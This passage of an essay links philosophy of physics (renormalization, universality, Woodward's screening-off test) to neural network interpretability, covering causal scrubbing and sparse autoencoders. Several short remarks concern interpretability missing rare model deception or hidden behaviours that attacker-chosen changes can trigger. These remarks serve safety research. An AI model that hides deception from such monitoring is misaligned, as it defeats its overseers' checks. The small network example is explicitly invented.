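The claim that fixed points need infinite systems rests on how renormalization changes the correlation length. If each round replaces three atoms in a row with one block, it also divides the correlation length by three, because we now measure that length in blocks. A fixed point does not change from round to round, so its correlation length must equal a third of itself, which is possible only if it is zero or infinite. At a critical fixed point it is infinite. A real vessel of xenon cannot have an infinite correlation length, because its droplets cannot be larger than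 the vessel. For this reason, Batterman called the appeal to an infinite limit "ineliminable" in 2011, as Saatsi and Reutlinger recount. He accepted that fluids consist of finitely many molecules, but claimed that a theory which describes them correctly may still fail to explain what they do.

Margaret Morrison, another philosopher of physics, went further. She held that renormalization is "the source of physical information" as well as a way to calculate (quoted in Franklin 2019, *Universality Reduced*). She also wrote that what happens in a finite system is "in many ways, irrelevant" to explaining universality. Saatsi and Reutlinger read her as drawing a conclusion about what exists. Many philosophers hold that if our best explanation of something requires an entity, we have reason to believe in it. If fixed points are such entities, and no finite collection of molecules has one, then critical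 phenomena involve something beyond finite collections of molecules.

Saatsi and Reutlinger grant, for the sake of argument, that the explanation needs fixed points. Using Woodward's account of explanation, they find three statements in the renormalization argument about what would have happened if things had been different. Xenon would belong to a different universality class if it had a different number of dimensions, if its order parameter had a different symmetry, or if the forces between its atoms had a sufficiently different range. None of these statements describes what would have happened if the fixed point had been different. On their view, an explanation commits us only to what the outcome depends on. They treat the fixed point as a tool for finding those dependencies, or as the philosopher John Norton put it, one of the "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

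Physicists calculate β from the flow near the fixed point, so one could object that β does depend on the fixed point. But nobody can change a system's fixed point except by changing the system's dimension, its symmetry or the range of its forces, so it is hard to see what believing in the fixed point would add. The reply requires us to accept Woodward's kind of account, and it addresses only Morrison's claim about what exists. Saatsi and Reutlinger admit that they haven't derived, from molecules alone, why the space of Hamiltonians contains fixed points that attract so many flows.

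They doubt that this gap is special to renormalization. A round trip that crosses every bridge in a city exactly once is possible only if each piece of land has an even number of bridges. In eighteenth-century Königsberg none did, so no such trip was possible. It isn't clear what it would mean to explain this in terms of the bridges' atoms. If cases like this show that explanations are irreducible, then irreducible explanations are very common, and critical phenomena are not particularly good evidence for them.

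A finite example shows how little the explanation depends on the system being infinite. If a fluid near its critical point has a correlation length of 1,000 atoms, then after six rounds of coarse-graining with blocks three wide, the correlation length is 1,000/729, or about 1.4 blocks, and the flow has turned away from the critical fixed point. The fluid never reaches the fixed point, yet an irrelevant deviation with y = −1 has already shrunk to 1/729 of its original size. If y is only −0.1, about half of the deviation remains, so a finite system can show traces of details that would disappear in an infinite one.

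Butterfield reaches a similar conclusion from several cases in physics, arguing that the striking behaviour that is exact in the infinite limit already appears in a weaker form before the limit. Franklin makes the point using Norton's distinction between idealization and approximation. An idealization describes a different, infinite system, while an approximation uses the easier mathematics of infinity to describe the finite system we have. The six rounds above support calling the fixed point an approximation.

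Batterman seems to need something like this too. He agrees that renormalization explains the behaviour of real, finite systems, because they start close to the critical ones and we can follow the flow near the fixed point. He remarks that if it explained only infinite systems, it would be "Hardly worthy of a Nobel prize!" Butterfield reports that in 2010 Batterman softened his view of these infinite limits and no longer treated them as real obstacles to relating the two theories. Fixed points do require infinite systems, but this doesn't show that a theory of finite systems can't provide the explanation.

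### Where scale invariance comes from

Franklin tries to supply the missing account using lower-level facts. He calls a higher-level explanation reducible if each dependency it cites follows from, or is explained by, a lower-level dependency, and if lower-level facts justify leaving out the details it omits. In this case, the reduction depends on scale invariance, the property of looking the same at different magnifications.

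Power laws have no built-in scale. If a quantity varies as the cube root of distance, doubling the distance multiplies it by 1.26, whether we go from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. An exponential such as e^r, where r is the distance, does have a built-in scale, so going from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 2.7, but going from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 22,000. If a system near its critical point looks alike at many scales, then features tied to one scale, such as the size of a molecule, can't matter much to its large-scale behaviour.

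Franklin then explains in terms of molecules why a fluid should look alike at many scales. Turning a liquid into vapour normally takes energy, called latent heat, because the molecules have to break free of one another. At the critical point the latent heat falls to zero. The compressibility also grows without limit, so a tiny change in pressure produces a huge change in volume. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, and the fluid fills with bubbles of all sizes. These bubbles scatter light, turning the clear fluid milky white. During ordinary boiling the compressibility also grows without limit, but the latent heat is not zero, so the fluid doesn't fill with bubbles of all sizes.

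In a magnet, patches of reversed spins correspond to bubbles. Below the critical temperature, a large patch requires too much energy to persist, but at the critical temperature, patches can grow as large as the magnet.

Fluids and magnets thus become scale invariant in somewhat different ways. Franklin doesn't think this matters, because the details in which the systems differ can become irrelevant through one mechanism in xenon and another in iron, as long as they all do. This is his answer to the worry that several bottom-up accounts can't together explain one pattern.

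His account is more of a sketch than a derivation. He admits that the argument is hard to make quantitative, and that existing theories of how bubbles form in water don't reach the critical point. He also assumes, without arguing for it here, that the shared symmetry and dimension are reducible. But he does show roughly how scale invariance arises from the behaviour of molecules, so it isn't an extra principle imposed from above, as Morrison's view suggests. We can also see from the molecular account when the higher-level one stops being reliable, because each fluid starts to behave in its own way as the bubbles shrink.

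### Causal or mathematical

Another argument for independence appeals to mathematics. A father can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. This explanation doesn't depend on any facts about strawberries themselves, and it would still be true if the laws of physics were different. Some philosophers think that renormalization explanations are noncausal in a related way. They hold that only mathematics remains once we remove the causal details that turn out to be irrelevant. Saatsi and Reutlinger also classify these explanations as noncausal and mathematical, but they don't conclude that they are irreducible.

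Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, thinks that philosophers have been too quick to accept that renormalization explanations are noncausal. Many causal explanations use mathematics. For example, when we calculate the effect of one billiard ball on another from Newton's laws, we are still describing a cause. She proposes that an explanation is noncausal only if some noncausal element is the main reason it succeeds and that element lacks a "causal-tether" to the phenomenon. The billiard-ball calculation has such a tether, unlike the arithmetic of strawberries. She aims to shift the burden of proof by arguing that the usual reasons for calling renormalization explanations noncausal are too weak, and she doesn't claim to have shown that these explanations are causal.

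With respect to autonomy, renormalization seems closer to the billiards example than to the strawberries example. The mathematics shows what follows from short-range forces in three dimensions, but whether xenon has short-range forces is a physical fact, and sufficiently long-range forces would give different exponents. Physicists can also change the effective number of dimensions by making a magnet into a thin film. Even if it sounds odd to call a number of dimensions a cause, the explanation depends on facts about the atoms and how they interact, so calling it mathematical doesn't make it independent of the lower level.

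### Reducible and still needed

The five-step argument therefore fails if "autonomous" means that we cannot derive the higher-level explanation from the lower level. "Autonomous" can also mean that we can use the explanation without information about the lower level. A theory can be autonomous in this second sense but not in the first.

Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, stresses how well fluid mechanics predicts and explains flows, even though it treats fluids as continuous and doesn't mention atoms. An engineer who has measured the density and viscosity of water can calculate its flow through a pipe without knowing that molecules exist. Physicists can nevertheless derive the equations from molecular collisions, at least for thin gases. The derivation leaves the engineer's theory just as useful and adds nothing new to measure. Batterman objects that a standard reduction of this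 sort still doesn't explain how such different fluids can obey the same equations. To explain that, we need to know which molecular differences the equations are insensitive to, which is again a question about molecules.

A reducible explanation can still be indispensable. Franklin, who argues for reducibility, says physicists should keep the renormalization explanation because it is simpler than any molecular account, holds up better when the details change, and applies to more systems. No other framework predicts as precisely which systems will share the same exponents.

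Fisher's imaginary computer suggests that we would need higher-level explanation even with unlimited computing power. To find out what the exponent depends on, the computer's owner would have to compare many runs, and she would rediscover the higher-level explanation, that the exponent depends on dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces. Ross argues similarly from biology that when different lower-level causes produce the same kind of effect in different cases, the lower-level detail can be objectively less explanatory than a higher-level factor that covers all of them. Ross doesn't think that this supports strict autonomy.

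How much a higher-level theory depends on lower-level facts varies with the question we use it to answer. To predict β for xenon, we need only its universality class, which requires knowing that the forces between its atoms are short-range but little else about them. To predict the temperature at which xenon becomes critical, about 290 K, we need either a measurement or far more detail about those forces.

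Batterman doesn't deny that some such information is necessary. He quotes Fisher's remark that anyone who introduces an order parameter without understanding the microscopic level still assumes that this level exists and has certain general properties of locality and symmetry. The order parameter varies over distances between the atomic and the visible, and Batterman's book *A Middle Way* (2021) builds a general view of physics around this intermediate scale.

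We also need some reason to think that the omitted details are irrelevant. Higher-level measurements can provide one. Guggenheim had good evidence in 1945 that the chemistry of his fluids didn't matter, decades before anyone could derive it. But such evidence covers only the conditions people have tested. Measurements on a Heisenberg magnet with a slightly preferred axis would show little sign of its crossover to Ising behaviour unless they were taken very near the critical point. Someone who knew about the preferred axis could predict the crossover without those measurements.

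## The screening-off test, and how feature descriptions fare on it

Suppose a pigeon pecks at red targets and ignores all others. Changing a target from scarlet to green stops the pecking, so its shade matters. But as long as the target is red, whether it is scarlet or maroon makes no difference. Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory autonomy* that high-level explanation is possible when low-level details make no further difference in this way, which he calls conditional irrelevance.

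Let U stand for the high-level variables, L for the low-level ones and E for the outcome we want to explain. L is irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if:

1. some intervention on U changes E
2. some intervention on L changes E
3. once we fix the values of U, further interventions on L that are consistent with those values leave E unchanged

U then screens off L from E. The second condition excludes cases where there is nothing to screen off. For example, Newton's theory of gravity ignores the colour of falling bodies, but no lower-level theory suggests that colour should matter, as Woodward (2023) remarks in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*.

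Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, writes the third condition as a probability:

P(A | B and b) = P(A | B)

Here A is the outcome, B is a high-level fact and b is one of the low-level states that could underlie B. The faster the molecules in a kettle move, the more likely the water is to boil. But if we already know the water is at 100 °C, learning the speed of each molecule doesn't help us predict whether it will boil.

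Total cholesterol fails the test because two people with the same total can run different risks of heart disease. Low-density cholesterol promotes the disease and high-density cholesterol inhibits it, so we need to know how much of each a person has. Robertson contrasts this with an imaginary pigeon that pecks at every red target except those with a wavelength of 653 nanometres. We can repair the generalisation that the pigeon pecks at red targets by stating that exception, but no list of exceptions would repair a generalisation about total cholesterol and heart disease.

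Some systems may have no small set of variables that passes the test. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, call this "model chaos" and point out that if it were the norm, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. This problem mostly doesn't arise in physics, but we can't assume the same for neural networks.

### Degrees, outcomes and reduction

Screening off is rarely complete. A few unusual arrangements of a gas's molecules would make it behave differently from other gases at the same temperature, pressure and volume. Woodward therefore accepts weaker versions of the condition, in which it holds for almost all low-level states or for a wide range that includes the most likely ones.

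A high-level theory may also need a little information from the level below. The Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, have the same form for water and oil, but using them requires one molecular-level property, the fluid's viscosity, which measures how strongly it resists flowing. In smooth flow through a pipe, doubling the viscosity halves the flow at the same pressure. Once we know the viscosity and fix the fluid's pressure, density and velocity, rearranging its molecules makes no difference to most questions about large-scale flow.

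Autonomy also depends on the outcome we ask about, as with xenon's critical exponent and its critical temperature. The classical theory of thin gases explains much of their behavior but predicts the wrong specific heats (how much energy it takes to warm them by one degree), and correcting this requires quantum mechanics. In Robertson's example from biology, we can use European robins' evolutionary history to explain why they migrate, without any quantum mechanics, but explaining how they find their way does seem to require it. She concludes that autonomy is a property of particular facts, and that calling a whole theory autonomous is shorthand for saying its central facts are.

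A theory can be autonomous in this sense and still be reducible, as fluid mechanics is. Robertson adds that a completed reduction can improve the high-level theory by showing where it has exceptions.

Woodward claims only that high-level explanations are no worse than low-level ones when the condition holds. Some of his critics want an argument that they are better, even for someone who could produce both. But Woodward also requires an explanation to show what the outcome depends on. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. We are in much the same position with a network's weights. They determine every output, and anyone who has them can compute it, but a list of the weights doesn't show which changes would make a difference.

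### Humans, Martians and ferrets

Woodward argues that multiple realizability is not enough for autonomy, though philosophers have often treated it as enough. He uses the Martian example to show why. Suppose everyday psychology, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, is true of human brains only when their wiring and chemistry are in one very special condition, and any small change makes its generalisations fail. Suppose it is also true of Martians, who have silicon brains, but again only in one special condition.

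Humans and Martians in this example have the same psychology but very different brains, so the psychology is multiply realizable. Yet it is not autonomous at all, because to know when it will break down, we would need to know human neurobiology for humans and Martian neurobiology for Martians. Real brains seem to tolerate much more low-level change. Neurons fire erratically, die and form new connections all the time, while a person's habits and opinions stay fairly stable. This stability supports autonomy, and one kind of brain can have it even if no other kind realizes the same psychology. Likewise, finding the same feature in two language models doesn't show whether it would survive small changes inside either of them.

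The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that multiple realizability is rare. They count two supposed realizers as one if they are alike, and if the realizers differ, they will almost certainly differ in some of their effects, which makes Polger and Shapiro doubt that they realize the same property. In one of their cases, experimenters destroyed the pathway that carries sound to the thalamus in ferrets, and nerves from the eyes connected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could then use their auditory cortex to see, but they did worse than normal ferrets at some fine visual discriminations. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired and normal ferrets do not realize the same property in two different ways.

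Woodward replies that Polger and Shapiro have ignored the outcome in question. Oil and water differ in viscosity and in their effects on someone who drinks them, but equations of the same form still describe how both flow. Similarly, the two kinds of ferret can both perform some visual tasks even if they differ on others. Polger and Shapiro also point out that the rewired auditory cortex develops columns like those of the visual cortex, so the realizers may not be different after all. Woodward calls this strategy "heads I win, tails you lose", because it counts both similarities and differences against multiple realizability. He thinks the columns help explain how such different tissue can do the same job, which is the kind of question Batterman asks about fluids and magnets.

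### Changed states and changed laws

A description can be stable under one kind of low-level change and fragile under another. Franklin (2018), in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, distinguishes changes in the state of the parts from changes in the laws they obey. We can predict how a rubber ball will bounce from a few numbers, such as its mass, diameter and springiness, however its molecules are moving. But a bag of rubber balls and tacks sometimes bounces and sometimes doesn't, depending on how the contents lie, so without looking inside we can at best give probabilities. Franklin says the theory of the ball has autonomy from microstates, which a theory of the bag would lack.

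Autonomy from microlaws means that the description would still hold if the laws or constants governing the parts were different. A theory can work very well without this autonomy. In Franklin's example, a particle's measured squared mass is the difference between two enormous numbers set at much higher energies. For a particle of 125 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), the two numbers must agree to about one part in 10³⁴. Raising the larger one by one part in 10³³ would roughly triple the particle's mass. But the numbers are the same in every experiment, so physicists can measure the mass once and ignore where it came from. Franklin concludes that such theories succeed because they are autonomous from microstates.

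Universality near a critical point involves the other kind of autonomy, since it compares systems with different Hamiltonians, such as xenon and carbon dioxide.

In a network, the activations correspond to the state of a physical system and the weights to the laws of physics. The weights of a single finished model are fixed, so a feature description only has to be stable under changes in activations. Physicists never have to deal with a change in the constants of nature, but AI developers routinely change weights when they fine-tune a model or release a new version. A feature description that passes the test on one version could therefore fail on the next.

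### A small example

To apply the test to a network, we fix the strengths of its features, resample everything else from other inputs and measure how much the output still varies. The following example is invented, and uses the earlier three-neuron layer with its French direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The later layers compute a score for each possible next word. The score for a certain French word is three times the French strength plus 0.1 times the third activation. The score for a question mark is the French strength plus the third activation. Eight inputs give these results:

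| Activations | French strength | Score, French word | Score, question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| (0.4, 2.2, 1) | 2 | 6.1 | 3 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 6.0 | 2 |
| (−0.4, 2.8, 2) | 2 | 6.2 | 4 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| (4, −3, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6, 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

If we run the first input but swap in the activations of the second, third or fourth, the French strength stays at 2 and the score for the French word stays between 6.0 and 6.3. The variance of this score is 0.0125 among inputs with the same French strength and 9.0125 among all eight. Fixing the French strength leaves only 0.14% of the variance, so the feature screens off the rest of the layer almost perfectly for this outcome.

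For the question mark, the variance is 1.25 among inputs with the same French strength and 2.25 overall, so French strength leaves 56% of the variance unexplained. The French feature makes a difference to this outcome too, but someone who knows only the French strength will predict it badly.

If fine-tuning changes the 0.1 in the first score to 2, fixing the French strength now leaves 36% of the variance in the score for the French word, even though the inputs, the activations and the feature are unchanged. The description was stable when the activations changed, but not when the weights changed.

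We also have to choose the replacement activations from states that the network actually reaches. The state (2, 1, 500), for example, has the same French strength of 2, but with the original weights it gives the French word a score of 56. If no input drives the third neuron to 500, this isn't evidence against the description, just as we wouldn't reject the theory of the rubber ball because it fails for a ball whose molecules are all flying apart.

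### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns this kind of resampling into a general test and tries it on two small networks. A researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those on which the step gives the same result. If a part is supposed to detect even numbers, for example, the algorithm can swap in its activation from any other even input (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

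The test is strict because it makes all these replacements at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the test intervenes on every connection in the network, and links the replacements to interchange interventions, which researchers also use to match networks to algorithms.

Setting a part's activation to zero is a simpler way to test whether the part matters, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that this can cause disruptions that never occur naturally in the model. It can also make an important part look useless. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a network whose training randomly switched parts off. The network normally relies on its first two parts, but it uses a third if the second is switched off. Setting the second part's activation to zero makes the network use the third, so performance hardly changes. Replacing the second part's activation with one from another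 input supplies the wrong information without triggering the third part, so performance drops.

Resampling can still produce combinations of activations that never occur, because activations taken from different inputs may each be normal on their own. According to the appendix, the combined inputs should be "somewhat reasonable", but it leaves open which correlations have to be preserved. Even a successful swap can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing activations along some directions can alter behaviour through a dormant pathway, one that doesn't normally carry the feature.

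In the first of Redwood's experiments, a small network judged whether strings of parentheses were balanced. The researchers proposed that some parts of the network check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while another part checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. A version of the hypothesis that included details of how the network carries out the first check recovered 88% of the performance. A version with details of only the second check recovered 84%, and a version with details of both recovered 72%.

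The second experiment concerned induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B earlier in a text expects B after the next A. Researchers had described a simple mechanism for this in small language models, but it recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood's researchers then allowed for several complications, such as comparing three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, and recovered 86%.

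These percentages are easy to misread. On this scale, 100% is the network's original prediction error, and 0% is its error when its answers are shuffled among the questions. Shuffling gives a confident network a very large error. If it raised the error on the parentheses task from almost nothing to 4, a score of 72% would correspond to an error of about 1.1, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% probability. One of the researchers later admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores.

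A false hypothesis can also pass. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that mistakes can cancel out. And if a hypothesis leaves out a part that only hurts performance on the chosen data, scrubbing it may improve performance and hide other gaps in the hypothesis.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, came to see its main contribution as a negative result, because the explanations tested with it did poorly. He wrote of faithful explanations for models beyond toy size, "I think that no such explanation has ever been produced". Partly because of these results, he and his colleagues stopped working on interpretability. A commenter replied that an explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. That is good evidence that networks can have descriptions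 that pass the test, but it leaves open whether large language models do.

### What the features leave out

For large models, researchers usually run a cruder test. They replace the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much worse the model predicts text. The standard measure is the loss in nats, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next.

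*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an added loss of 0.08 to 0.24 nats across nine language models. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.089, so the probability of the correct next word falls by about 9% on (geometric) average. Pythia-6.9B has the worst result, a fall of 21%. With its activations replaced, its loss is 3.205, slightly higher than the 3.190 of an intact Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth as many weights and was tested on the same number of predictions.

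The loss in performance was even greater for a much larger model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers substituted the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers often report such results as the share of loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. This can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If zeroing Llama's activations raised its loss from 2.73 to 10, an added loss of 0.089 would count as 98.8% recovered. Comparing the reconstruction's loss with that of smaller or less trained models gives a better sense of how much is missing.

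An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and a remainder, so these experiments set the remainder to zero. Some of the added loss may therefore come from putting the model in a state it never normally reaches, rather than from removing information in the remainder. We could instead keep the reconstruction and take the remainder from another input, as in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. This is closer to Woodward's condition. Ideally the two inputs would have the same feature strengths, but an exact match is very hard to find with thousands of features.

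The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct seems to carry information. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. In Gemma 9B, both contribute to the added loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither looks like harmless noise. Sometimes a single direction accounts for much of the added loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that letting the direction of greatest variation bypass the autoencoder reduced the added loss by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 11% for any of the other eight models.

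Larger dictionaries leave a smaller remainder, but they also make the test easier to pass. If we fix enough features, we fix the activations, and nothing is left to resample. Woodward calls a theory trivially autonomous if it reproduces every distinction of the level below. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this because only a few features are active on any one input. Still, the full dictionary can be much larger than the layer it describes. According to the appendix, a complete explanation may have to be as large as the model would be if each of its parts had only one meaning. Such a description could match the network closely without simplifying it much.

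Average loss is also only one outcome, and seldom the most important one for safety. An added loss of 0.09 nats could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that 99 predictions in 100 are unaffected and the other gets worse by 9 nats, which makes the correct word about 8,000 times less likely. If a model rarely deceives anyone, the features could miss its deception and still give a low average loss. To find out, we would have to fix the features, resample the remainder and count how often the model deceives. If that number changes, the features have left out something that affects whether the model deceives.

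## Attempts to apply renormalization to neural networks

Even if no resampled remainder we test changes how often a model deceives, an untested one might. Physicists can use renormalization to work out which details of a magnet fade at large scales, and how fast, without testing every magnet. Greenspan and colleagues, who include physicists and AI safety researchers, propose a research programme for getting a similar result for neural networks.

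### The guarantee they want

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of renormalization. In the first, implicit renormalization, the network does the coarse-graining, either during training or as it processes an input. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At high noise only the overall composition is visible, and edges and textures appear as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale. Language models also seem to track both features that change slowly over a text, such as its topic, and features that change with every word, but their training doesn't impose a scale.

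In explicit renormalization, a researcher uses a tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to coarse-grain a trained network. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, while one with a larger dictionary has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Dictionary size therefore roughly controls the resolution of the description. Greenspan and colleagues want the tool's finest resolution to match the finest structure the network has learned, since an autoencoder could otherwise draw distinctions that the network doesn't make.

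Either kind of scheme starts with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff between coarse and fine, and at least one observable with a maximum allowed error. An observable is a measurable quantity that the coarse description must preserve, such as the model's accuracy or how often its outputs are deceptive. The scheme should return fewer features, rank them by how much they affect the observable, and bound the effect of the features it drops.

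The bound is the hard part. Let z stand for the features we keep, r for the part we drop and X for the observable. The guarantee is that

|X(z, r) − X(z, r′)| ≤ ε

for any two values r and r′ of the dropped part. This is Woodward's third condition with a small tolerance, and it has to hold even for rare changes that someone might choose in order to cause a catastrophe.

We can prove such a bound for the earlier three-neuron layer. When the French strength is fixed, only the third activation can change the French word's score, and its weight is 0.1. If that activation always lies between 0 and 3, the score can change by at most 0.3, so ε = 0.3.

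The proof is easy because we know the range of the third activation and only one simple step separates the layer from the score. If 30 layers followed instead, and we knew only that each at most doubles the size of a change, a change of 0.01 could grow to about 10 million. The true effect is probably far smaller, but to prove this, we need a reason why it always is. In physics, the reason often comes from locality. Distant parts of a system affect each other only through what lies between them, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread.

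Random tests can't replace the proof. If 1,000 random changes all leave X within ε, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would break the bound. An attacker also wouldn't choose changes at random.

Work on very wide networks often ranks features by variance, which can also place features that matter for safety too low. A feature that reaches a strength of 10 on one input in a million, and is otherwise zero, has a variance of 0.0001. Background noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a variance of 0.0004, so it would rank higher, even if the rare feature triggers a hidden behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues recognise a related danger from what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect what happens at large scales. Their suggested remedy is to choose observables carefully, which requires some idea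 of what the hidden behaviour might be.

### Random networks of great width

Universality is best understood in networks that nobody has trained yet. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its output weight and φ is a fixed function. Before training, the weights are random numbers. The output on any input is then a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, so the central limit theorem applies to it just as it does to coin flips. If φ turns negative numbers into zero and the weights are Gaussian, a single neuron's contribution has an excess kurtosis of 15. The output of five neurons has an excess kurtosis of 3, and the output of 500 has 0.03.

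The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights are jointly Gaussian on any finite set of inputs, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero here, so its statistics depend only on its kernel, K(x, x′), the average product of the outputs on two inputs. Drawing the output weights from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution with the same variance gives the same kernel.

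*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) describes networks of finite width using an analogy with particle physics. The Gaussian process corresponds to non-interacting particles, and departures from it correspond to weak interactions, which shrink as the network widens. This is real universality, but it leaves much more undetermined than universality in fluids does. The dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter are enough to fix xenon's critical exponents, whereas a wide network's statistics depend on a whole function of two inputs, which changes with the activation function φ and the number of layers.

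### Why the standard limit learns no features

The factor of 1/√N determines how much training changes the weights. Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If every neuron's activation shifts by 1/√N in the helpful direction, the N shifts add up to √N, and dividing by √N gives the required change. At a width of 10,000, each activation moves by only about 1%, and at infinite width it doesn't move at all. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In this regime, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes all of training, which makes the mathematics tractable.

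Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that people disagree about what feature learning is but agree that it requires the hidden activations to change. In the lazy regime the activations don't change, so the network ends training with the same random features it started with.

Dividing by N instead of √N fixes this. Shifts of 1/√N would now change the output by only 1/√N, so each neuron has to shift by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. The output begins close to zero and grows as the neurons adapt. Dividing by N is called the mean-field scaling in networks with one hidden layer, and the maximal update parameterization extends the idea to networks of any depth.

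The same effect appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron network. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. When the output was multiplied by 30, the error still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

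Learning features can also greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In an example from Ringel (2025), *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, the input has d dimensions, but the correct answer depends on only one direction, through a linear term and a small cubic term. A Gaussian process learns the two terms separately and needs on the order of d³ examples for the cubic one, which is 125,000 when d is 50. A network that learns features can find the direction from the linear term, and then only has to learn a cubic function of one variable.

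Ringel also notes that trained networks approach the Gaussian-process limit only if they have far more neurons in a layer than training examples. Language models have thousands of neurons in a layer and train on trillions of words, so they are far from this limit. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the programme behind Greenspan and colleagues' paper, includes a reply to a reader saying that neither author thinks real AI systems are in this regime. A Gaussian model can capture only correlations, and both authors consider it "a big accident" that this is enough to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the approach will work on language models.

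### Removing the modes a network can't learn

Gaussian processes are still a good place to see what renormalization of a learning system involves. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, break the function to be learned into independent components, or modes, each with an eigenvalue λ. After η training examples with noise of variance σ², the process has on average recovered this fraction of a mode:

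λ / (λ + σ²/η)

With σ² = 1 and η = 100, it recovers 99% of a mode with λ = 1, half of a mode with λ = 0.01 and about 1% of a mode with λ = 0.0001.

Howard and colleagues remove the modes a few at a time, starting from the smallest eigenvalues. In the simplest case, removing a mode has the same effect on the others as adding its eigenvalue to the noise:

σ² → σ² + λ

The coarse-graining stops at the first mode that the process can learn. The amount of data therefore determines how far to coarse-grain, and nobody has to pick a cutoff by hand.

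Suppose 5,000 modes have λ = 0.0001. Removing them by renormalization raises the noise from 1 to 1.5, which lowers the recovered share of the mode with λ = 0.01 from 50% to 40%. Deleting them without adjusting the noise would leave the prediction at 50%. Each of the 5,000 modes is negligible on its own, but the renormalized description keeps their combined effect in a single number, the noise.

Replacing a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction deletes the remainder, much like deleting the 5,000 modes. *Renormalization Redux* suggests that researchers should at least model the difference between a network and its interpretation as Gaussian noise, instead of only measuring its size. This doesn't require fixed points or critical exponents, and researchers could try it on existing models.

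However, a single noise level can be the wrong summary of what we drop. Howard and colleagues give an example with one input, x, drawn from a bell curve, and a process that can represent only multiples of x and x² − 1. The target is x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. But a sample of 100 points contains few extreme values, and near zero the target looks like −10x³ + 15x, which does correlate with x. When they remove the x² − 1 mode, the noise level comes to depend on x, and the theory then predicts a small response, which simulations also show. The effect is tiny in this example.

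Their method removes modes without rescaling the ones that remain, so it can't sort perturbations into relevant and irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step for networks close to the Gaussian limit. In a magnet, each perturbation from the fixed point has one exponent, y, but in these networks it can have a range of exponents because its different contributions grow at different rates. For one perturbation they study, with typical settings, the range is 1.4 to 2.4, so a round with ℓ = 3 multiplies the contributions to that perturbation by factors from 4.7 to 14.

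Nearly all the perturbations they consider are relevant, whereas nearly all the chemical details of a fluid are irrelevant. They do find a kind of universality, in that models that differ on small datasets become alike on large ones. More training data leaves fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the perturbations have less room to grow. However, the models converge on a Gaussian process, and the calculation assumes that the networks were already close to one.

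### Distance, scale and fixed points

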